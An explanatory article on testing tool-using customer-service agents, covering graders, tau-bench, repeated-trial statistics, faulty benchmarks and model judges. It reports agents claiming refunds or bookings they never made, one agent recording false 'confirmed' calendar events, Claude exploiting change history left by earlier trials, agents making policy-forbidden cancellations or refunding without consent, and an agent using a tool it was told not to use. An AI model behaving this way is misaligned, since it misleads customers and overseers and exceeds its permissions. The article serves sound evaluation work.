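# Evaluation methods for tool-using and conversational AI agents in production

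## What is being tested, and the parts of a test

A tool-using conversational agent is a program that talks with a person and operates other software on that person's behalf. Its main component is a large language model, a system trained on text that produces a reply to whatever text it receives. Ordinary software around the model passes it the user's messages, offers it a set of tools and carries out its tool calls. A tool call is a structured request to another program, such as looking up an order, searching the returns policy or refunding $80. "Agent" means the model and the surrounding software together.

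Companies now use such agents in banking, insurance, retail and their own back offices. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed the builders of 86 systems in live or pilot use and interviewed 20 teams. Just over half of the systems served a company's own employees and 40% served outside customers. In 68% of systems, builders let the agent take at most ten steps before a person intervened. The sample leaned towards the researchers' professional networks, so the percentages are rough.

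### Why one answer is not enough

The older way to test a language model is to send it one question and mark the answer right or wrong. This works for quiz questions, but much of what goes wrong with an agent happens between the first message and the last.

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) took tasks that models handle well in a single message, such as writing a short program, and split each instruction into pieces. A second model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models, average performance fell from about 90% to 65%. The models guessed details they had not yet been given, offered a finished answer too early, and kept relying on it after new information had made it wrong.

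Those models are old now, but newer ones have a related weakness. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) tested nine agents on 2,620 dialogues of three requests each. The opening request left out essential information. For example, a user wants to know when "a big game" is on, but mentions the Lakers only if the agent asks. The best agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, resolved 69.6% of individual requests but all three requests in only 39.8% of dialogues. If the three results had been independent, the second figure would have been about 34%, so failures cluster somewhat. All nine agents scored lower on the follow-ups than on the opening request. Part of that drop may come from the scoring, because the model grading each request saw only the tool results for that request and could mark an agent down for reusing information it had found earlier.

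An agent also takes actions, so its mistakes can do damage without a person acting on what it says. For example, it can refund the wrong order. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) checked 15 models for four kinds of rule-breaking in simulated customer service, and incorrect charges and refunds were the most common.

Finally, the same agent behaves differently from run to run. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran 19 office tasks ten times each on six models, with tools that always returned the same result for the same request. The closing replies matched word for word less than 5% of the time, so a test that compares wording would fail many good runs. The sequence of tools was much more consistent, with an average similarity of 0.87 on a scale where 1 means identical, and the details inside the calls averaged 0.69. Lowering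 the model's randomness setting does not eliminate the variation. Rabanser and colleagues set it to zero wherever the model allowed and ran every task five times, and agents able to solve a task still often failed it on another attempt.

### The parts of a test

For example, a customer might contact an online shop because an $80 kettle arrived cracked. The shop did not answer two earlier messages, and the customer is annoyed and wants a refund. The shop's support agent can look up orders, read the returns policy, verify a customer's identity, issue refunds of up to $100 and send confirmations. Larger refunds go to a human colleague.

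Anthropic's January 2026 guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, outlines a test for a case much like this one and supplies most of the terms used here. A *task* is a test case, made up of starting conditions and success criteria. Here the starting conditions are a database containing an open complaint and an order that was delivered and not refunded, plus a description of what the customer knows and wants. Each attempt by the agent is a *trial*. A second language model, called the *simulated user*, plays the customer.

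Each trial leaves two things behind. The *transcript* is the full record of messages, tool calls and tool results, which many engineers call a trace or trajectory. The *outcome* is the state of the shop's systems at the end, above all whether an $80 refund exists against that order. A *grader* is any rule, program, model or person that scores some part of the trial, and one task can have several. Adapted to the kettle, the graders in the guide look like this:

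| Grader | Evidence | Condition for a pass |
|---|---|---|
| State check | Outcome | The complaint's status is "resolved" and the refund's status is "processed" |
| Tool-call check | Transcript | The agent verified the customer's identity, refunded no more than $100 and sent a confirmation |
| Length check | Transcript | The conversation took no more than ten turns |
| Model judge (a language model used as a grader) | Transcript | The replies showed empathy, explained the resolution and rested on the policy the agent had looked up |

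The team then decides whether a trial must pass every grader or only reach a combined score. Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several components, because an agent that understands the complaint and verifies the customer but mishandles the refund is better than one that fails at the first message.

Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, a guide to testing coding agents, and Anthropic both warn against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls on complex tasks, since agents often find valid routes that the test's designer did not foresee. For example, it doesn't matter whether the agent reads the policy before or after the customer's order. The identity check is still needed, because a refund to an impostor can leave the same database entry as a refund to the customer, and only the transcript shows whether the agent asked who was writing.

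A test involves two layers of software with similar names. The *agent harness*, or scaffold, is the software around the model that makes it an agent, and the test measures it along with the model. *AlphaEval* (2026), a set of 94 tasks from seven companies that use agents in their core business, provides evidence that the scaffold matters as much as the model. A model's published score is therefore a poor guide to a product built on it. The *evaluation harness* sits outside the agent. It prepares the database, starts the simulated user, runs the trials, stores the transcripts and adds up the grades. It must also restore a clean starting state before each trial. If the refund from one trial is still in the database when the next begins, an agent that does nothing may pass the state check. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal coding tasks by reading the change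 history left by earlier trials.

The vocabulary is not settled. In January 2026, NIST, the US standards institute, introduced a draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and invited comments on which terms the field should standardise. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excluded agent tests from its own best-practice document because they raise further questions about reliability, scaffolding and the sealed-off environment where the agent runs.

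### "Your refund is done"

Suppose the transcript of the kettle trial ends with a message that the refund is done. The message shows what the agent wrote, but whether the customer will get the money depends on the database, and the two differ often enough to matter.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls the mismatch "false success". The study used 9,876 recorded trials from tau2-bench, a public set of simulated customer-service tasks with automatic checks on the final state. In one airline case, the agent announced a $686 refund, but the database had no record of it. False success accounted for 45–48% of failed trials in the airline and retail tasks, or roughly one in ten of all trials in those tasks. It accounted for only 3% of failures in the telecom tasks, where the simulated user can also inspect and change the state of the system. Because only one domain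 gives the user this role, Advani does not treat it as the proven cause. The study classified failures by phrases in the closing message, a crude method, but human readers agreed with the results in 91.5% of a sample of 200.

A false report can also spread to other records. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reported a flight booking as complete without checking the page that would have shown whether it was. The agent then created two real calendar events with the status "confirmed". Anyone who opened the calendar would have seen what looked like independent evidence of the booking.

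Checking for a successful tool call is better than relying on the agent's prose, but it doesn't confirm the outcome. In the office workflows of *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), agents often called the correct tool with the wrong contents. In one case, the call created a personnel task with the status "draft" when the instructions required "ready". In the shop, a similar error would be a refund of $8 instead of $80, or a refund of $80 on the customer's other order. A state check for the kettle should therefore compare the amount and the order number, and confirm that nothing else has changed.

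### New abilities and old ones

How to interpret a pass rate depends on why the team chose the tasks. Anthropic distinguishes capability tests from regression tests. A capability test measures what an agent can newly do, so it should use tasks the agent mostly fails at present. A regression test checks that the agent can still do what it must after every change to the model, instructions or tools. Its pass rate should be close to 100%, and a drop means something has broken.

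For the shop, the cracked kettle task belongs in the regression set. A refund split between a gift card and a credit card, which the agent usually gets wrong, belongs in the capability set until the agent handles it reliably, and then moves to the regression set. Averaging the two sets together can hide regressions. With 40 old tasks and 10 new ones, an update might raise passes on the new tasks from 2 to 6 while lowering passes on the old ones from 40 to 36. The total would stay at 42 out of 50, even though the agent would now fail four kinds of customer it used to help.

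A capability test can no longer show improvement once an agent passes every solvable task. For regression tests in customer service, the harder requirement is consistency. Engineers measure it with pass^k, the probability that all k independent trials of a task succeed.

### Collecting the first tasks

Many teams have no test set. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 15 worked without one and relied on user feedback, monitoring and live experiments. One of the other five wrote its tasks from scratch with expert-labelled answers, and four put theirs together from existing test cases, logs and support tickets.

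Anthropic thinks teams put off building evaluations because they believe they need hundreds of tasks, and suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple ones drawn from real failures. Tasks can come from the checks developers already make by hand before a release, the bug tracker and the support queue, starting with the failures that hurt users most. Google suggests starting with just one recent mistake and the one obvious action that the agent missed.

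The argument for such a small set is that early changes to an agent tend to have large effects. If an agent succeeds about half the time, chance alone will typically move its score by about 11 percentage points on 20 tasks and 7 points on 50, with one trial per task. A fix that raises the success rate on refunds from 40% to 80% will stand out from this noise, but a three-point change will not. Most changes to a mature agent are about that small, so testing one takes more tasks or more trials.

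The set should include cases where the agent shouldn't act. If every simulated customer deserves a refund, an agent that refunds everybody gets a perfect score. Besides the cracked kettle case, the set needs a customer who writes long after the return period, one who has already been refunded, one asking about somebody else's order, and one whose $140 purchase has to go to a human colleague. Anthropic had the same problem with web search in its Claude app, and had to test both questions that call for a search (the weather) and questions that don't (who founded Apple).

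Each task also needs a reference solution, a worked example that passes all the graders. For the kettle, this is a short run in which the agent verifies the customer, refunds $80, sends the confirmation and closes the complaint. For the late return, it is a conversation that ends with a clear explanation and no refund. Producing a reference solution proves that the task is solvable and exposes faulty graders, which are fairly common. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research results, partly because a grader that expected 96.124991… rejected 96.12. It scored 95% after the test was repaired and the model was given a less restrictive scaffold.

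However, a reference solution does not settle what counts as success. Anthropic suggests that two experts should independently reach the same verdict on a trial, and that the task description should make clear everything the graders check. Even then, an agent may find a solution that the test's designers did not expect. The same Claude model "failed" a flight-booking task in tau2-bench by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that left the customer better off. Anthropic considers this the better solution. An airline might disagree, so its test set would have to record whether using the loophole counts as success.

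### The kinds of evidence

A state check cannot detect rudeness, and a simulated customer cannot prove that real ones are satisfied. Teams therefore combine several kinds of evidence, each suited to a different question:

- Are the records right at the end, and are they right every time? Checks on the final state over repeated trials.
- Did the agent follow policy, explain itself and treat the customer decently? Transcripts read by model judges and human reviewers.
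- Can it cope with a customer who reacts to its replies? Conversations with simulated users.
- Do simulated users behave like the customers they stand for? Experiments that compare them with real people.
- Can it guide a user who has to do part of the work? Tests with shared control, in which the user can act on the system too.
- Do its answers rest on the right documents? Tests with a known collection of texts.
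- Can it hold a conversation by telephone? Tests with live speech, including interruptions and noise.
- What happens when somebody tries to trick it, or a tool breaks? Tests with hostile inputs and deliberate faults.
- Does it help real customers? Monitoring and A/B tests, which assign users at random to one of two versions.

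## Checking the final state over repeated runs

A state check compares the records at the end of a trial with those a correct trial would leave, so it exposes a refund that the agent announced but never made. Inspecting the agent's code would not expose the missing refund, according to Banerjee in *How to Evaluate Production AI Agents*, an article from the customer-records software company Salesforce. The model's output during the conversation determines whether the refund tool is called, and two runs with identical code and instructions can differ.

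### How τ-bench works

The best-known test built on state checks is *τ-Bench* ("tau bench"), which simulates customer service in a shop, an airline and other businesses. Sierra, which builds customer-service agents, released it in June 2024 and still maintains it. The trials in Advani's study of false success came from the second version.

Each business has a database of customers and orders. The agent can access the database only through tools, such as one that looks up an order and one that files a return. A written policy defines what the agent may do. The simulated user has a short instruction that the agent never sees.

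In one of the shop tasks, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions on sale. The policy allows a return or an exchange on a delivered order, but not both. Under her instruction, she wants whichever saves her more money if she can have only one, and she wants to hear both amounts. The return saves her $54.04 and the exchange $41.64. A good agent identifies her, finds the order, notices the restriction, looks up the cheaper versions, quotes both amounts and files the return once she agrees.

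To grade the trial, a program restores the original database, carries out the reference solution on it (here, a single return) and compares the result with the database the agent left. It also searches the agent's messages for the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The trial scores 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise, so an agent that files the right return but gets one figure wrong scores 0. The order in which the agent looked things up doesn't affect the score.

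Checking the final state works only if the task has one correct result. Without the sentence about saving money, an agent that arranged the exchange would have served Mei Davis just as well but failed the check. Task writers therefore have to rule out every other acceptable result, and they often miss one.

In 2024 GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, passed about 61% of the shop tasks. It passed 42.0% of the airline tasks on the first version's leaderboard, published with the code in *τ-bench*. More recent scores for the shop, telecom and airline tasks are in LLM Stats' *Tau2 Retail* and *Tau2 Telecom* and an August 2026 *τ²-Bench Airline leaderboard*. Scores for the banking domain, which is new to the third version, are in the announcement of Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*.

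| Domain | GPT-4o in 2024 | Best listed score in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | about 61% | 91.9% (Claude Opus 4.6, May) |
| Airline | 42.0% | 79.9% (Claude Fable 5, August) |
| Telecom | not yet in the test | 99.3% (Claude Opus 4.6, May) |
| Banking | not yet in the test | about 25% (GPT-5.2, March) |

Sierra repaired tasks and changed the graders between versions, so the two columns give only a rough measure of progress. The telecom tasks no longer distinguish the best models from one another, and Stanford AIMS's *tau2-bench*, an entry in a public collection of test results, lists the whole second version as saturated. Salesforce had the same problem with its CRMAgentBench test and added tasks that withhold key information or require a refusal. Banerjee reports that the strongest model scored 96% on the easy tasks and 66% on the hard ones.

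### Counting repeated successes

An average score conceals whether an agent fails the same tasks every time or different ones on different days. Suppose a team runs each task n times and the agent succeeds in c of those trials. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k trials out of n, the usual estimates are:

pass^k = mean over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − mean over tasks of C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

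For a given task, pass^k is the share of all possible groups of k trials in which every trial succeeded, and pass@k is the share in which at least one did. Suppose a task has 6 successes in 8 trials, and k = 4. Of the 70 possible groups of four trials, 15 contain only successes, so pass^4 is 15/70, or about 0.21. Because only two trials failed, every group of four includes at least one success, so pass@4 is 1.

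Raising the success rate of 0.75 to the fourth power, which gives 0.32, overstates consistency on average, because a lucky set of trials raises the result by more than an equally unlucky set lowers it. The counting formula is unbiased, but it needs at least k trials per task. With exactly k trials, each task contributes either 0 or 1, so a team interested in pass^8 should run more than eight trials per task.

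Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough, and pass^k for agents that must behave reliably every time. For example, pass@k suits a coding tool because a programmer can discard bad patches and keep one that works, while pass^k suits a refund agent because customers should not have to make repeated attempts.

Two agents with the same average can differ greatly on these measures:

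| | Agent A: succeeds 75% of the time on every task | Agent B: always solves three quarters of the tasks, never the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 75% | 75% |
| pass^8 | 10% | 75% |
| pass@8 | over 99.9% | 75% |

Agent A can complete every task, but not on every run, so its builders should look for what changes between runs. Agent B fails the same customers every time, so its builders need to find out what those customers have in common. Pass^8 does not measure the chance that the next eight customers all get what they need, which is 10% for both agents if the customers' problems are drawn at random from the test set.

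GPT-4o's early airline results were closer to agent B's. Its score fell from 42.0% for one success to 27.3%, 22.0% and 20.0% for two, three and four successes in a row. If every task had been equally hard for it, pass^4 would have been about 3%, so it must have solved some tasks nearly every time.

Newer models also give inconsistent results across repeated runs. *T1-BENCH* (Winata, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on bookings and other services in 25 domains, with three trials per task. Claude Opus 4.6 had a pass@3 of 50.67% and a pass^3 of 34.48%, so it succeeded on some attempts and failed on others in about one task in six. A model judge still rated its conversations 4.98 out of 5 for helpfulness on average. To pass, an agent had to reproduce every tool call in the reference solution, which is a stricter test than comparing final states, so some of the failed runs may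 have completed the task correctly with different calls.

### How much a score can vary by chance

Running an agent eight times on each of 40 tasks gives 320 trials, but not 320 independent pieces of evidence. Suppose a team tests agents A and B this way. Treating each agent's trials as independent gives a standard error of 2.4 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 75% ± 5. That interval is far too narrow for agent B because its eight trials on a task always agree, which means the last seven add no further evidence.

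The remedy is to average the trials within each task first, and then work from the m task averages:

standard error = standard deviation of the task averages / √m

For agent B this is 0.44/√40, or about 7 points, and the interval widens to 75% ± 14. For agent A, whose task averages differ only by chance, the formula still gives about ± 5. Running more trials gives a more precise estimate of how the agent does on the tasks in the set, but the team needs more tasks to learn how it handles other requests. If the team cares only about those 40 tasks, as it might with a regression set, the interval should reflect only the variation between trials of the same task.

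Published rankings are often based on less evidence than this. *TAU-bench Airline*, Princeton University's leaderboard for the original airline tasks, has 26 entries, each from a single run of 50 tasks. First place scored 56% and eighth scored 48%, a gap of four tasks. The standard error of each score is about 7 points, so the order of the top eight could easily be due to chance. In the August 2026 airline results, the top four models are within 1.1 points of each other.

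### Comparing two versions

A team that has rewritten its agent's instructions can find out whether the new version is better without a precise score for either. It should run both versions on the same tasks and subtract the results task by task. Hard tasks tend to be hard for both versions, so the subtraction removes much of the variation that widened the interval for agent B.

For example, suppose an old version passes all eight trials on 24 of 40 tasks, four of eight on another 8 tasks, and none on the last 8. The new version passes every trial on the middle group and matches the old version on the rest, so the average rises from 70% to 80%. If the team treats the two scores as separate samples, the 95% interval for the gain runs from about −8 to +28 points, so the change might be worthless. If the team instead compares the versions task by task, the differences are 50 points on eight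 tasks and zero on the others. Their standard error is 3.2 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 4 to 16 points.

With one trial per task, only the tasks where the two versions get different verdicts help show which version is better. Suppose eight tasks go from fail to pass and two go from pass to fail. The score on 40 tasks has risen by 15 points, yet two equally good versions would split those ten tasks at least that unevenly about 11% of the time.

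Running the old version twice shows how many verdicts change with no change to the setup, and the number can be large. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) cites earlier work on coding agents in which replacing the software around the model changed the verdict on no more tasks than rerunning the same configuration did. The old and new versions also need the same simulated user and graders, or the comparison will measure those changes too.

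### When the test is wrong

Repeated trials cannot correct a faulty grader, because it makes the same mistake every time. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined ten widely used agent tests and found that seven could misjudge whether an agent had succeeded. On τ-bench, they tried an agent that does nothing. It passed 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, where an agent built on GPT-4o had scored 35%. The do-nothing agent's results did not vary between trials, so its pass^k was the same for every k.

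The cause was a group of tasks in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The correct result is an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing passes. A second crude agent, which sent the customer all the data it had, reached 40% and 9.6%, because a few more tasks required only that some short text appear in a message.

Any team can run a do-nothing agent on its own tasks before it tests a real one. When the agent should refuse a request, the graders should also look for evidence that it checked the booking and told the customer. A current airline task in EvalScope's *tau3 bench*, for instance, has an empty list of expected actions and a written assertion that the agent should refuse to cancel. Such an assertion prevents a do-nothing agent from passing only if it counts towards the score.

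Zhu and colleagues also recommend that a state check accept every end state a correct solution could produce. The check for the flight-booking task did not, so Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" the task by using a loophole in the airline's policy. A team finds such a gap only by reading the failed transcripts.

#### Faulty answer keys

Princeton's page *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports known faults in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. Some answer keys named the wrong passenger or required cancellations that the policy forbade. Other tasks were ambiguous or asked for changes to flights on dates that had already passed. The best accuracy was 58.8% on all 50 tasks and 83.1% on the 26 without known faults, which are listed separately in *τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

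*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Amazon, separated the steps that change the database from those that only read it. Each additional wrong change cut the odds of success by up to 92% in the airline tasks and 96% in the retail tasks. A 92% cut in the odds would lower an agent's chance of success from 80% to about 24%. The scoring rule accounts for part of this effect, since a wrong change usually leaves a database that doesn't match the reference. For the same reason, one wrong expected action in the reference makes every correct trial fail.

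Sierra used the Amazon analysis in the third version, released in March 2026, which contains more than 75 task repairs. The repairs remove wrong expected actions, clarify instructions, fix impossible constraints and add missing fallback behaviour. A simple way to find tasks that may need repair is to look for those that a capable agent never solves. According to Anthropic, when a leading model fails all 100 trials of a task, the task is most often broken.

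Zhu and colleagues offer a statistical correction for the remaining errors. If a share e of the recorded verdicts is wrong, and passes and failures are equally likely to be wrong, a recorded success rate p becomes e + (1 − 2e)p. In their example, 11.65% of the reference answers in a test of database queries were wrong, so a recorded 80% would become 73%. The assumption does not hold for the airline tasks, where faulty answer keys mostly caused good agents to fail. The correction would move those scores in the wrong direction, so the only good option is to repair the keys.

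Repairing a benchmark tends to change scores more than rankings. *Benchmarks as Software* reports faults in 28 of the 89 command-line tasks in *Terminal-Bench*. Fixing them raised scores by up to 12 points but hardly changed the ranking of 19 agents. When Sierra corrected the grading of its banking tasks, Liu found that 4 of 136 pairs of models swapped order and Gemini 3 Flash rose from ninth place to a tie for fifth. That is a small change overall, but it matters to a company choosing between two models that swapped places.

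Each reported score should include the version of the tasks and graders used. One release of the benchmark's second version changed the success criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. When Liu applied the new criteria to 800 saved trials, 77 verdicts changed, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. Sierra now lists results from its latest major release separately from those from older releases.

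#### Leaked answers and missing grades

In December 2025 Princeton removed all of one agent's results from its airline leaderboard. The agent's software showed the model worked examples before each conversation, and the file of examples contained tasks from the test. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the project's paper, reports that log analysis revealed a major bug in τ-bench agent software after the team had paid for expensive runs. A state check can't detect leaked test tasks, because an agent that copies the answer still leaves the database correct. The same leak can happen inside a company that takes both its test tasks and the examples in its agent's instructions from one queue of support tickets.

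Liu found a different error on the same leaderboard. The original τ-bench grades a trial only if the conversation ends with the agent transferring the customer to a human or the simulated user signing off. Princeton's general-purpose agent often sent a closing message and stopped without triggering either ending. Only 51% of its trials were graded, and the leaderboard counted the rest as failures. On the 41 tasks that involve the database, the Princeton agent seemed to trail an agent written for this test by 13 points.

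Liu then graded the missing trials from the saved records, without rerunning any agents. The general-purpose agent's accuracy rose from 30% to 43%, and the gap closed. Most of the gain came from tasks that required no change to the database, which an agent that did nothing would also pass. But in 23 trials the agent had made the required change to the database and received no credit. Princeton's team reproduced the finding and added a warning to the leaderboard. Liu suggests publishing each score with the share of trials that reached the grader, which would have revealed the problem immediately.

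### What the database cannot show

Some failures don't show in the final state, even when the tasks and graders are sound. Reading a record doesn't change it, so a state check will pass an agent that tells a caller someone else's address. Banerjee describes an agent that retrieves the right marketing figures after calling a tool it had been told not to use. CRMAgentBench marks such a trial as failed because it checks the tools, their arguments and their order as well as the final state.

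Consent is harder to check. The shop policy in τ-bench requires the agent to list the details of any change and get the customer's "yes" before making it, but the score does not depend on this. If the agent worked out the two sums, filed Mei Davis's return and only then told her, the database and the figures would both be right and the trial would score 1. A customer who only asks whether a cracked kettle qualifies for a refund may prefer a replacement, and an agent that refunds the $80 in its first reply takes that choice away. Checking the tool calls would not catch this either, because asking the customer is not a tool call, so a person or a model judge has to read the conversation.

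## Grading the conversation with model judges and human reviewers

A grader has to read the conversation to judge consent, tone, clarity, and whether the agent should have transferred the customer to staff. The customer with the cracked kettle has already written twice without a reply, so a curt message would make things worse even if the refund went through. A message like "your request has been actioned" would leave them unsure whether any money is coming. A program can confirm that a transfer happened, but not whether it should have. If the customer mentions that the kettle also gave them an electric shock, staff should take over, even though an $80 refund is within the agent's limit and leaves the database correct.

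An agent can also violate the policy and still reach the right result. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) cites a study by Rabinovich and colleagues of τ²-bench's airline tasks, in which 8–17% of the calls that changed data violated the policy even when the final database was correct.

A busy support line produces more conversations than its staff can read, so many teams use a model to grade the transcripts. Writing the model judge's instructions takes an afternoon, but its scores mean little until the team has measured how often its verdicts are wrong, which takes longer.

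### Writing the judge

A judge needs one narrow question to answer. "Was this a good conversation?" combines tone, accuracy and policy, so the team can't tell from a "no" what to fix. Anthropic recommends using a separate, isolated judge for each dimension. In the kettle example, one judge might decide only whether the customer agreed to the refund before the agent issued it.

The rubric then defines each verdict in writing:

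> **Pass:** before the refund call, the agent stated the amount and the customer agreed to it, or the customer had already asked for that refund.
> **Fail:** the refund call came first, or the customer had only asked whether a refund was possible.
> **Unable to tell:** the messages before the refund call are missing.

Borderline cases take most of the work. Someone responsible for the refund policy has to decide whether "I suppose so" counts as agreement. Otherwise, the result will depend on the judge's interpretation, which may change each time.

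Pass-or-fail grading works better than a ten-point scale. Few rubrics define what separates a 6 from a 7, and judges tend to bunch their scores near the top. For example, the T1-BENCH judge gave an average of 4.98 out of 5 to an agent that often failed. If degrees matter, the team can split the question into several yes-or-no questions.

The "unable to tell" option lets the judge avoid inventing a reason for a verdict. A person should read the conversations it marks this way, because dropping them would inflate the score if bad conversations are harder to classify than good ones.

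Engineers should also check what text reaches the judge. In some of Im's trials, a model had to approve each database change before the agent could make it, but the software passed on only the first 800 characters of each message. In one shop trial, the order's status began at character 950 of a tool result, so it was cut off. The checking model rejected a legitimate change five times, mostly on the grounds that nothing in the conversation confirmed the status.

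A cheap first test of a model judge is to damage a good transcript and check whether the verdict changes. *BabelJudge* (2026) does this systematically for judges that choose the better of two transcripts. It swaps tool names, inserts calls to nonexistent tools, removes required arguments and adds useless steps. In the kettle refund example, a judge's verdict should change when $80 becomes $8 in the tool call. If it doesn't, there is no point in paying people to label transcripts for that judge yet.

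### Comparing the judge with people

Once the judge passes that test, people label a sample of transcripts with the same rubric, without seeing the judge's verdicts. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) does this well. Three experts independently labelled 100 transcripts from five agent configurations, and each expert received exactly the information the judge had. Extra information could have caused disagreements that weren't due to the judge's reading of the transcripts.

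At least two people should label each transcript, because a model judge can hardly match people who disagree with one another. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025), a test of AI travel agents, treats the disagreement among three annotators as the approximate limit on how closely a judge can match them. The comparison slightly favors the humans, because it measures each annotator against the median of the three, which at least one of them always matches exactly, but measures the judge against each annotator separately.

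The obvious measure of agreement is the share of transcripts on which judge and person give the same verdict. This misleads when most trials pass. Suppose people label 100 conversations and pass 90 of them:

| | Judge that passes everything | Judge that can tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Good conversations passed (of 90) | 90 | 85 |
| Bad conversations failed (of 10) | 0 | 7 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 92% |
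| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.59 |

The first judge is useless, but its raw agreement is only two points lower. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) warns of the same trap. Cohen's kappa avoids it by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the rate at which the two would agree if each assigned its verdicts at random but kept its overall pass rate. The second judge passes 88 of the 100 conversations, so chance agreement is 0.90 × 0.88 + 0.10 × 0.12, or 0.804. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.804)/(1 − 0.804), or 0.59. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

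Human reviewers can also score poorly on this measure. Im and a colleague each labelled 120 customer-service conversations for policy compliance and agreed on 65%. After they met, settled on a narrower criterion and labelled again, agreement rose to 74.2%. Kappa was still only 0.31, because both now marked most conversations as compliant and would have agreed on about 63% by chance. The narrower criterion also counted a conversation as compliant if the final state complied, even if the agent had made and corrected missteps along the way. This made the question easier to answer but ignored much of what reviewers read transcripts to find.

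When failures are very rare, a few disagreements can make kappa low even for a fairly good judge, so a team should also report the underlying counts. In the table, the second judge caught seven of the ten bad conversations (70%), but with so few examples the true rate could be from about 40% to 90%. The labelled set therefore needs far more failures than a random sample would supply. Complaints and failed state checks are good places to find them.

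### Correcting the pass rate

The labelled set gives two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of good trials that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad trials that it fails. The judge's observed pass rate combines good trials passed correctly with bad ones passed by mistake:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

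true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70 passes 80% of trials. The true pass rate is (0.80 + 0.70 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.50/0.65, or about 77%. Out of 100 trials, the judge passes about 73 of the 77 good ones and 7 of the 23 bad ones.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, took this formula from Rogan and Gladen's 1978 paper on screening tests. They show that the direction of the error depends on how good the agent is. The judge in the example overstates true rates below about 86% and understates those above it. An agent that really succeeds 95% of the time would score only 92%, because it has so few bad trials that the judge wrongly fails more good trials than it wrongly passes bad ones. The judge also shrinks differences, so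 if a new version of the agent is 10 points better, the observed gain will be 6.5 points.

The number of human labels limits how precise the correction can be. If people have labelled 100 good and 100 bad trials and the judge has graded another 1,000, the 95% interval around the 77% is about ±7 points. Having the judge grade a million trials would narrow it only to about ±6, because the uncertainty in the judge's sensitivity and specificity remains. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten trials of each kind first, then using the remaining labels on whichever kind contributes more to the uncertainty.

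Any change to the judge's model or prompt changes its error rates. The team can easily measure the new rates by running the new judge on the old labelled set. A change to the agent is harder to deal with. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that error rates measured on one agent apply to a new agent only if they stay stable between the two. A judge may score a new version higher because its replies are longer and more confident, and the team would mistake the higher score for progress. Human reviewers should therefore label some of the new agent's transcripts before anyone relies on the comparison.

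### How judges err on agent transcripts

Researchers have documented many biases in model judges that grade written answers. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) lists a preference for longer answers, whichever answer comes first or last, the judge's own writing, and answers with citations, even invented ones. When judges grade agents that take actions, leniency is a more worrying error than these biases.

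Im ran 2,160 conversations on τ²-bench's retail and airline tasks, with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini as the agents. GPT-4.1-mini also served as the judge, giving each transcript a single pass or fail. When it graded the same conversation twice, it repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of conversations. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the benchmark failed.

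The 120 conversations with human labels show which side was wrong. Weighted to represent the full set, they show that the judge wrongly passed 39.9% of all conversations on task success and wrongly failed 1.8%, which implies a sensitivity of about 0.97 and a specificity of about 0.08. The pass rate of such a judge can't be usefully corrected, because the divisor in the correction formula is less than 0.05, so an error of one point in the observed rate would move the corrected rate by more than 20 points.

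In 11 of the labelled conversations, the agent made a change to the database that the policy forbade. In one airline task, for instance, a customer asked to cancel a reservation that didn't qualify, and the agent cancelled it. The conversation ended politely and the judge passed it. Im then tried stronger judges, with and without the policy document, and gave all of them the full transcripts:

| Grader | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct conversations failed (of 55) |
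|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Rule: was a change expected, and did one happen? | 0 | 2 |
| The benchmark's own scoring | 0 | 9 |

The policy document made no useful difference to the weak judge, and it made the strong judge fail nearly everything. With the two counts added together, a one-line rule with no model in it made 2 mistakes, while every judge made at least 11. But the rule passes a refund of $8 when the customer should get $80, and it needs to know in advance whether a change is due. Im suggests recording this for each type of request, but whether an airline should cancel a booking depends on the ticket as well as the request.

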